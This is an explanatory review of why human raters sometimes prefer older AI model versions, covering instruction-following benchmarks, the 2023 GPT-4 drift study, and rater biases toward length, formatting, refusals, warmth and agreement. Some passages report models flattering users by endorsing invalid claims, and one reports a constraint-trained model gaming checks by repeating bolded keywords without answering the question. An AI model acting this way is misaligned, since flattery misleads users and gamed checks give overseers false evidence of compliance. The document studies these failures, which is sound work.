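Developers who build software on these models appear to switch much faster. Vercel runs a gateway through which a company's software can send requests to models from many providers. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and within four days it was receiving 22% as many requests as Claude Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026). Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reported that models on the gateway had a half-life of six weeks by November, and that most traffic went to models less than two months old.

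Vercel's customers are probably quicker to switch than most, since easy switching is an important reason to use a gateway. Many also use several models at once. An earlier edition, Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index*, found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average. A new model can therefore gain traffic without replacing an old one, and some of its first requests presumably come from developers trying it out. Four days is also very little time for developers to establish that a model follows instructions better.

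Companies sometimes change versions without judging the new model. An alias can move their software to it automatically, and they have to leave a model that is retired. Other companies switch for reasons such as price or speed. Suppose a property management firm has a language model write tenant notices of no more than 50 words, and switches to a newer version because it costs half as much. The traffic figures would not show whether the new version keeps to the limit more often than the old one, so the firm would have to count the words in the notices.

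## Tests that check instructions directly

A direct check tests whether an answer follows each instruction, regardless of how much people like the answer. Suppose the landlord asks again for a notice about the water, this time in under 50 words, with no apology, and beginning with "Thursday". The older version writes a curt 30-word notice that meets all three constraints. The newer version writes a friendlier notice that suggests filling a kettle, but it is 64 words long. Many raters would prefer the newer notice even though it breaks the word limit.

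| Check | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 words | Pass | Fail |
| No apology | Pass | Pass |
| Begins with "Thursday" | Pass | Pass |
| Score by constraint | 3 out of 3 | 2 out of 3 |
| Score by whole prompt | Pass | Fail |

The whole-prompt score is stricter because an answer that misses one constraint scores the same as one that misses them all. It also drops quickly as prompts include more constraints. If a model satisfies each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, it satisfies every constraint in a three-constraint prompt only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

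### IFEval and IFBench

Google's IFEval is the starting point for most tests of this kind. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), Zhou, Lu and colleagues listed 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. They added one to three of these to each basic request, used a language model to find illogical combinations and reword the rest, and edited the results by hand. On the final 541 prompts, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual instructions, and it followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts.

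Such programs can be too literal. If a user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, a simple text match fails. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which also accepts an answer if it passes after the program removes bold marks, the first line or the last line. This raised GPT-4's whole-prompt score to 79.3%, but it can also pass answers that break the instruction. If the landlord's 64-word notice ended with a 16-word line about kettles, the program would delete that line and pass the notice because only 48 words remained.

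By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction. They built IFBench from 58 new kinds, such as writing two statements for every question, and attached them to unreleased requests from WildChat users. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. The lower scores may partly reflect harder instructions, since the team deliberately included challenging ones.

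Scores have risen since then, but not with every release. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, published results from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, up from 73.9% for GPT-5.4, but Grok 4.3 scored 81.3%, down from 82.9% for the older Grok 4.20. IFBench has about 300 prompts, so each gap amounts to five or six prompts. The order can also depend on the settings. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page in late November, Grok 4.3 with medium reasoning scored 83.3%, slightly ahead of Grok 4.20.

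Three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6% in May, although one, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers put more training into coding and tool use, and that precise instruction following rarely improves as a by-product. A version that is better overall may therefore be no better at keeping to a word limit.

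### Conversations and rubrics

Many instructions are too complicated for a simple program to check. Scale AI's *MultiChallenge* tests whether a model keeps following an instruction from the first message, remembers what the user revealed, edits the right version of a text and stays consistent with its own earlier replies. For each conversation, a person writes a yes-or-no question, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contain nuts. An AI judge then answers the question by reading only the model's final reply. AI judges using these questions agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, compared with 36% for AI judges that read the whole conversation without a question.

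The table shows scores from April 2026, with 95% margins of error.

| Developer | Older version | Next version | Newest version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 53.6 (±1.3) | Gemini 3 Pro: 65.7 (±2.2) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 71.4 (±1.7) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 63.2 (±1.6) | GPT-5.1: 63.4 (±2.1) | GPT-5.4 Pro: 69.2 (±3.1) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 57.2 (±1.0) | Claude Opus 4.5: 59.0 (±0.4) | Claude Opus 4.6: 56.0 (±1.1) |

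Google's models improved clearly with each version. The other two rows are harder to interpret because their newest models ran in a different form from the earlier ones. GPT-5.4 Pro follows OpenAI models that were not Pro versions, and Opus 4.6 ran without the thinking mode that the two older Opus models used. With maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 scored only 37.2, a drop so large that it could reflect a problem with the test run. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 51.2, 12 points below the thinking form in the table, and that gap is twice as large as any between the OpenAI versions shown.

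Scores from different dates may not be comparable. Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that Scale AI replaced the AI judge and revised 54 tasks, partly because some had more than one plausibly correct answer. They found that editing earlier versions was the hardest skill, with an average score of about 38.5% and a best score of 57.5%. A model needs this skill when, for example, a landlord asks for the second draft back with only the phone number changed. However, Scale AI kept only conversations that at least three of six leading models from 2024 had failed, so ordinary requests should go wrong less often.

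### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that a newer version followed instructions less well. The researchers gave the same prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tested simple instructions that did not depend on knowledge or reasoning, as well as tasks such as math and coding. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

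| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Answers yes or no in square brackets, as instructed (200 abstracts) | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Avoids "sorry" and "as an AI model", as instructed (100 sensitive questions) | 74% | 19% |
| Writes code that runs and passes the tests as delivered (50 problems) | 52% | 10% |
| Writes code that passes after the researchers remove any other text | 52% | 70% |

The June version also did worse at following two formatting instructions at once. Its accuracy fell by 24 percentage points when it had to remove quotation marks and add a comma to each word, though it followed each instruction alone about as well as before. GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change.

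Some of these declines are less serious than they look. In the first test, the June version put its answer in brackets but capitalized the first letter. Few people would mind, though software that expected lowercase might fail. In the coding test, the prompt asked for "the code only", but the June version added the marks that chat windows use to display code, which stopped the code from running. It had become worse at following that instruction, but once the researchers removed the marks, it solved more problems than the March version had.

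Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, made a similar objection to the paper's first draft, which did not include the corrected coding results. They argued that the draft showed a change in behavior but gave no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any ability. The draft's test of whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers also used only primes. When they tested 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime."

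Chen, Zaharia and Zou later tested equal numbers of primes and composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor may have got a different result because they left out numbers with small factors, while the March version could easily spot multiples of 2 and 5. The June version also did not follow the prompt's instruction to think step by step, giving answers that averaged only four characters, and Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this failure. Their objection weakens the claim that GPT-4 became less capable, but GPT-4 did stop following several explicit instructions.

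GPT-4 also got better at following at least one instruction. In a test that connected it to a program for searching Wikipedia, correct answers rose from 1.2% with the March version to 37.8% with the later one. The program required replies in a strict format, and in the paper's example the March version found the right answer but didn't follow the format. James Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. Arena voters preferred GPT-4's March snapshot, though perhaps not for how well it followed instructions.

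More recent models can also change under the same name. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 on long conversations twice, two months apart, using the same alias both times. The second test reversed the first one's result on whether harmful or helpful behavior outweighed the other.

### Repeating the same request

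Some differences between versions are only random variation. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice, the March version changed 2.8% of its answers and the June version changed 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed, so most of that difference was not random. They had set the models to vary their answers very little, so ordinary users may see more variation.

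A model that usually follows an instruction can still be unreliable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 136 groups of four closely related prompts. Each model answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. With five correct answers, this is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct. A single mistake in 24 answers therefore reduces a group's score from 100% to 33%.

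The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be correct. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 right about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual average was higher because mistakes tend to fall on the same few prompts.

Consistency can reveal an improvement that a single try hides.

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all 16 |
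|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

At each model's highest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's one-point gain over GPT-6 Astra on a single try is within the margin of error, but its nine-point gain in consistency is not. At the low setting, in the group of tasks that includes following strict constraints, GPT-6 Astra got all 16 answers right 91.7% of the time, compared with 57.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who upgraded and kept the low setting could find the new version much less dependable.

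Only 52 of the 544 prompts specifically test constraints, and 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images. Kelly and colleagues also chose prompts that earlier models had failed, so everyday requests should produce fewer errors. People answered 91% of the questions correctly on a single try, but the researchers did not test whether they would be right 16 times in a row.

### How closely preference tracks compliance

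The best way to measure this would be to have people choose between two answers and check both against the instructions. According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, annotators in one of Scale AI's earlier tests did both, rating how well each model followed the instructions and how the models compared with each other. But published figures for how often the two kinds of judgment agree are hard to find, and the closest evidence comes from AI judges.

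Pyatkin and colleagues trained a small model, Tülu 3, by rewarding it for satisfying constraints. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. In another run, they added a bonus for compliant answers that also scored well with a reward model trained on preferences, and a penalty for those that did not.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
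|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewards for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewards for constraints and preference | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training only for constraints made the model follow them much more often, but the judge found its answers much less appealing. Adding the preference reward restored most of that appeal but lost most of the improvement on IFBench. GPT-4.1 also rated answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts, and it preferred those from before the extra training. However, it saw the prompts without their constraints, so it could not credit answers for following them. People who had set the constraints might have judged differently.

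The link between compliance and quality also varied by model. Among four existing models, the two measures agreed most for a larger version of Tülu 3 and conflicted most for Qwen2.5-72B, which tended to prioritize the constraints over the main task.

Labels showing which of two answers is better can't replace a compliance check, because the better answer may still break an instruction. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) tried to use a collection of such labels, called LLMBar, and found it unreliable because "preference does not indicate instruction following".

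Simple arithmetic shows how little compliance alone can contribute to a preference rate. Suppose raters always choose an answer that satisfies every constraint over one that doesn't, and otherwise choose at random. Then

preference rate = 50% + (new version's compliance − old version's compliance) / 2.

The two-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on IFBench would produce a preference rate of 51%, and a developer would need about 9,600 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split. Large preference rates must usually have other causes. About a quarter of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward model training data contained an explicit constraint. If the same was true of its test prompts, and InstructGPT satisfied every constraint while the earlier model broke them all, that difference alone would have raised the preference rate to only about 63%, compared with the actual rate of 85%.

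### What direct checks miss

The one-word notice "Thursday" would satisfy all three of the landlord's constraints. It is under 50 words, contains no apology and begins with the right word, but the tenants wouldn't learn from it that the water will be off.

Models can learn to exploit this gap. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and some highlighted text. A model trained only on constraints repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never addressed the question.

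Some tests include constraints that few users would want. The prompt about flower prices also required the word "interview" five times in the answer, and a model that ignored this requirement might serve someone asking about prices better. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their constraints seem contrived, and that many real ones have no easily checked answer. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a request for a funny tone. Other constraints are too easy to be informative. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the answer to fewer than 487 words, but the sample answer is only about a dozen words long.

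Questions written by people, like those in MultiChallenge, can cover some unstated intentions. For the landlord's request, a person could add a question about whether a tenant would know when to expect the water back. A notice could pass this check and still give the wrong hours.

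## Why raters sometimes choose the older model

Raters may prefer an older version because it follows their requests better. They may also prefer it because it gives longer answers, refuses less often or agrees with them more. To show that one of these features explains a particular result, researchers need evidence that raters favor the feature and that the older version showed more of it. Most studies show only that raters favor a feature.

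### Length and formatting

Arena voters often choose between a long, heavily formatted answer and a short, plain one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the site estimates the effect of such differences, by adding terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

As before, s is a model's score. The four z terms measure how much longer A's answer is than B's and how many more lists, headings and bold passages it has. Each γ measures how strongly one of these differences is associated with winning. The software estimates the scores and the γs together. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, a model that always writes long answers gets a lower score than it would without the length term, which accounts for some of its wins.

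LMSYS measures each difference relative to the total. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which LMSYS then normalizes. Before that step, the landlord's first two notices, of 64 and 31 words, differ by 33/95, or 0.35. Answers of 520 and 500 words differ by only 0.02.

In LMSYS's regression, length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS scaled each difference to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, a model whose answer was one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's would win about 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. The same increase in lists would add about 5 points. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers contain more lists.

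The table shows how the adjustment changed some models' Arena ranks in August 2024.

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 17 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
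| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Before the adjustment, GPT-4o mini ranked above the older and larger GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. Afterward, it ranked slightly below, so its style had apparently helped it overtake the older model.

Style doesn't explain the two cases in the table where an older snapshot ranked above its direct successor. The May version of GPT-4o was ahead of the August version before the style adjustment and further ahead after it. The November version of GPT-4 Turbo also stayed ahead of the January version, but their ranks are so close that they may have been tied.

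### Refusals

A new version that refuses more requests will probably lose votes. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined 49,938 Arena votes on single exchanges. He labeled 3,500 answers by hand, used them to train a classifier with 88% accuracy, and used the classifier to label the rest.

| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
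| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |

Voters were slightly more tolerant of refusals that seemed justified. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 30% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. When the software flagged a request as illicit, refusals won 15% of the time, lost 34% and otherwise tied. Longer refusals also did better, perhaps because they gave reasons or suggested alternatives.

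Refusals may have contributed to the lead of GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot over the June one, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The June snapshot trailed by 49 Elo points, which means an expected score 7 percentage points below an even split. If each tie counts as half a win, an ordinary answer scores 51.5% and an ethical refusal 28.5%, a difference of 23 points. Pasch's regression, which adjusts for the two models and for features of both answers, implies a difference of about 35 points. For refusals alone to produce the 7-point shortfall, the June snapshot would have had to refuse an extra 20–30% of all prompts. Only 2.7% of the answers in Pasch's data were ethical refusals.

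People also tend to leave after a refusal. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared conversations in which the same model refused one risky prompt and answered a nearly identical one. Models vary their answers at random, so who got a refusal was partly luck. A refusal reduced the chance of the person sending another message by 17.4 percentage points for GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot, 13.4 for the November 2023 snapshot and 9.8 for the January 2024 one. About half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely showed no clear effect.

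Simple comparisons can greatly exaggerate how much refusals put users off. For an open model called Koala-13B, people were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but Kireyev's adjusted estimate was only 3 points. Many people who sent risky prompts would have left anyway. Pasch's study mostly avoids this problem because both models in an Arena vote answer the same prompt.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, found that stricter refusals by proprietary models allowed lower-quality open models to compete on risky prompts. An older version that refuses less strictly could presumably beat its successor on such prompts in the same way.

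A new version that admits it doesn't know, instead of inventing an answer, may also look worse to its users. In an experiment described in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

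People may also care more about how a model responds than about why someone asked. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the user's intent accounted for about 0.04%.

### Flattery and agreement

The idea that preference votes reward flattery comes largely from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared for Anthropic and had GPT-4 label how each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used those labels in a regression to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, although any single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage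 points. Truthful answers also did better, all else equal.

A user may be right, so agreeing with them isn't always flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable answer in three collections of votes.

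| Collection | More agreeable answer won | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, with raters from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When two Arena answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. Much of this preference was reasonable, because it also appeared when the user's factual claim was correct. But the more agreeable answer's lead grew to 23.4 percentage points when Arena users made invalid moral claims. In Community Alignment, the less agreeable answer was slightly ahead on such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest this difference depends partly on who the raters are and what the study asks them to judge. Arena answers also usually come from two different models, so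 the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways.

Experiments can separate these effects more cleanly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal matter with three unlabeled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them, but all three had the same instructions on tone and formatting. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In a separate study by the same team, people rated the agreeable and neutral chatbots about equally for practical advice and new perspectives.

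*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found in experiments that people rated agreeable answers as better. On average, they rated a flattering chatbot 9% higher for quality, and they said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

More flattery doesn't necessarily win more approval, however. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four chatbots by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions, then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of them. The two chatbots instructed to flatter people did no better than the ordinary version, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. People were less satisfied with the chatbot that put accuracy before agreement, rating it 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. They also found it less respectful, even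 though it was instructed to be respectful.

This fits Ibrahim and colleagues' result, because they told their neutral chatbot not to take sides, so it was probably less agreeable than an ordinary one. A developer could therefore lose approval by making a new version much less agreeable than the old one, but might gain little by making it more agreeable. Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions may have changed the chatbot's tone as well as how often it agreed.

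Flattery can explain a preference for the older model only if the newer one flatters less. Flattery shows little sign of generally changing in one direction between versions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models from several developers and found no substantial trend toward greater flattery over time. Individual releases can still differ sharply in how much they flatter, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update did.

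The GPT-5.6 models, which ranked below several older OpenAI models on HUMAINE, were a better candidate. In an automated analysis of 3,558 conversations, they were the least flattering models Prolific had measured. Bhatia concludes that this did not hurt their ratings, since raters complained mostly about brevity and a lack of warmth. But raters may miss flattery without recognizing it. The people who chose Ibrahim and colleagues' agreeable chatbot said it understood them, and someone who missed that quality in GPT-5.6 could easily describe the model as cold. Asking raters to compare GPT-5.6 with a version that was more flattering but otherwise identical would show whether flattery affects their choices.

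### Warmth and technical training

Arena's voters tend to prefer enthusiastic answers. In *Sentiment Control*, Arena used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena added tone and emoji count to its style adjustment, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. This supports the suspicion that the experimental Maverick owed part of its high score to its style.

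Bhatia argues that OpenAI's reasoning models rank low on HUMAINE because they lack conversational tuning, but this is harder to confirm. GPT-5.2 Chat is newer than the reasoning models it clearly outranked, so age may explain part of the gap. But age can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 ranked well above GPT-5 despite being older.

The GPT-5.6 family fits the argument less well. Among votes that picked a winner, Terra beat Luna with 69% on task performance and 56% on communication style. If conversational tuning determined the ranking, the gap should have been wider on style.

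Arena tests this more directly because it ranks chat and reasoning versions of the same release. The chat version of GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-5.2 High, which fits Bhatia's argument, but GPT-5 Chat ranked slightly below GPT-5 High. Tuning for conversation probably helps, but people don't always prefer the chat version.

If developers make a new version warmer to win votes, they may also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested this by training models on answers that GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer tone while preserving the facts. The warmer models were less reliable and more sycophantic.

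*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) questions whether training models to be warm makes them less accurate. On a set of math word problems, the smaller Llama 3.1 model's accuracy fell from 39% to 25% after extra training on conversations with their original tone, but was 41% after training on warm versions. A DeepSeek-R1 model lost 27 percentage points with the original conversations and 23 with the warm ones, while Qwen3-8B barely changed in either case. In these tests, the extra training itself seems to have caused most of the decline.

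### Easy prompts

When both versions handle a request well, raters have little but style to choose between. Suppose that the newer version wins 80% of the time when one answer is clearly better in substance, but only 40% when the choice comes down to style. If h is the share of prompts with a clear difference in substance,

preference rate = 0.8h + 0.4(1 − h).

The newer version loses overall whenever h is below 25%, even though it is much better on the prompts where quality differs.

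This situation may be becoming more common. Arena notes, in describing the AI model it trained to predict votes, that obvious failures become rarer and differences in quality subtler as models improve. In pilot studies for UPHELD, Subasic and colleagues found that raters couldn't consistently say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the team asked for a yes or no on each reply instead.

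Easy prompts probably explain some of GPT-5.6's low ranking on HUMAINE, but not all of it, since raters saw a difference in task performance in about six in ten comparisons. In some of those, liking a model's style may have led raters to judge its task performance as better too (a halo effect).

Raters may sometimes choose the older model because easy prompts hide the newer model's strengths. On Arena, GPT-5.2 High ranks below GPT-4.5 overall but above it on software requests, which is consistent with this explanation. GPT-5 High ranks below GPT-4.5 on both, so the explanation doesn't work for every newer model.

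### Errors that raters miss

Raters' mistakes can put the worse model ahead if they favor one side, but not if they are random. Suppose the older version's notice falsely states that the law requires 24 hours' warning, and the newer version's notice doesn't. A rater who doesn't check the claim may think the older version's notice is more thorough.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Sharma and colleagues found that people usually, but not always, preferred a truthful correction to a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake.

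When graduate students rechecked Arena votes on GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, their expertise didn't change which model won, but the gap in quality between the two was large. Errors that raters miss are more likely to change the result when two versions are close in quality, as they are in most of the reversals on Arena.

### When style is part of the request

Adjusting for style can discount real quality along with superficial appeal. LMSYS acknowledges this and gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining each step can make an answer both longer and better.

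Adjusting for length can have a large effect. If a newer version wins 60% of comparisons and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the older version's, its lead in the regression is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, which corresponds to a preference rate of 54%. That figure is fairer if the extra length is padding, but if it consists of details people needed, the adjustment has removed more than half of a real improvement.

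The regression also uses one length coefficient for every request. It makes the same correction whether the landlord asks for a notice of under 50 words or a detailed guide to shutting off the water, even though extra length breaks the first instruction and may help fulfill the second.

Tone can be part of the request too. Arena found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. An adjustment for tone could penalize a model for following that instruction. In a survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 92% of respondents said they judge answers by correctness, 59% by clarity and 41% by how well the answer fits into their work. An adjustment for length or formatting can easily remove some of the credit an answer gets for clarity.

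A score adjusted for length and formatting is most useful beside the unadjusted one. If an older version leads on both scores, those factors are unlikely to be the main reason. If it leads on only one, readers need to look at the answers to see whether the difference in style helped users.

### Matching causes to cases

The table applies this evidence to the main cases in which an older model did better. "Tested" means someone measured whether the cause explains that particular result.

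| Older model that did better | Possible cause | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March over June 2023, on Arena | Refusals, length or tone | Unknown | Refusals alone would have to be implausibly common |
| GPT-4o, May over August 2024, on Arena | Length and formatting | Tested | The older version stays ahead after adjustment |
| GPT-4o over o1-preview, on personal writing | Technical training | Suggested | o1-preview won on math, coding and data analysis |
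| GPT-4.5 over GPT-5 Chat, on Arena | Warmth | Suggested | OpenAI emphasized conversation when it released GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.6 Sol, on HUMAINE | Brevity, less warmth and easy prompts | Suggested | Raters' comments and the mix of topics |
| GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.6 Sol, on HUMAINE | Less flattery | Unknown | Nobody has tested a more flattering Sol |
| GPT-4o over GPT-5.1, for beginners | Explanations the prompt didn't request | Tested | Rewriting the prompts reversed the result, but only with AI judges |
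| GPT-3.5 over GPT-4o, in UPHELD | GPT-4o's wordiness | Suggested | A review of 60 turns, and scoring rules that penalized extra detail |

The table excludes the protests over GPT-4o's removal because people who know which model they are using may be attached to it for reasons unrelated to any one answer.

Researchers could test several of the suggested causes by changing an answer's style but not its content. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a way to do this for warmth. One chatbot produced a neutral answer, and a second rewrote it with a friendly opening, emotional words and emojis. Researchers could apply this method to model versions by having raters compare GPT-5.5's answers with Sol's originals and with warmer rewrites of them. If the preference for GPT-5.5 disappeared with the rewrites, a lack of warmth had caused it. If the preference stayed just as strong, the cause would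 have to be something else in the answers, such as missing detail.
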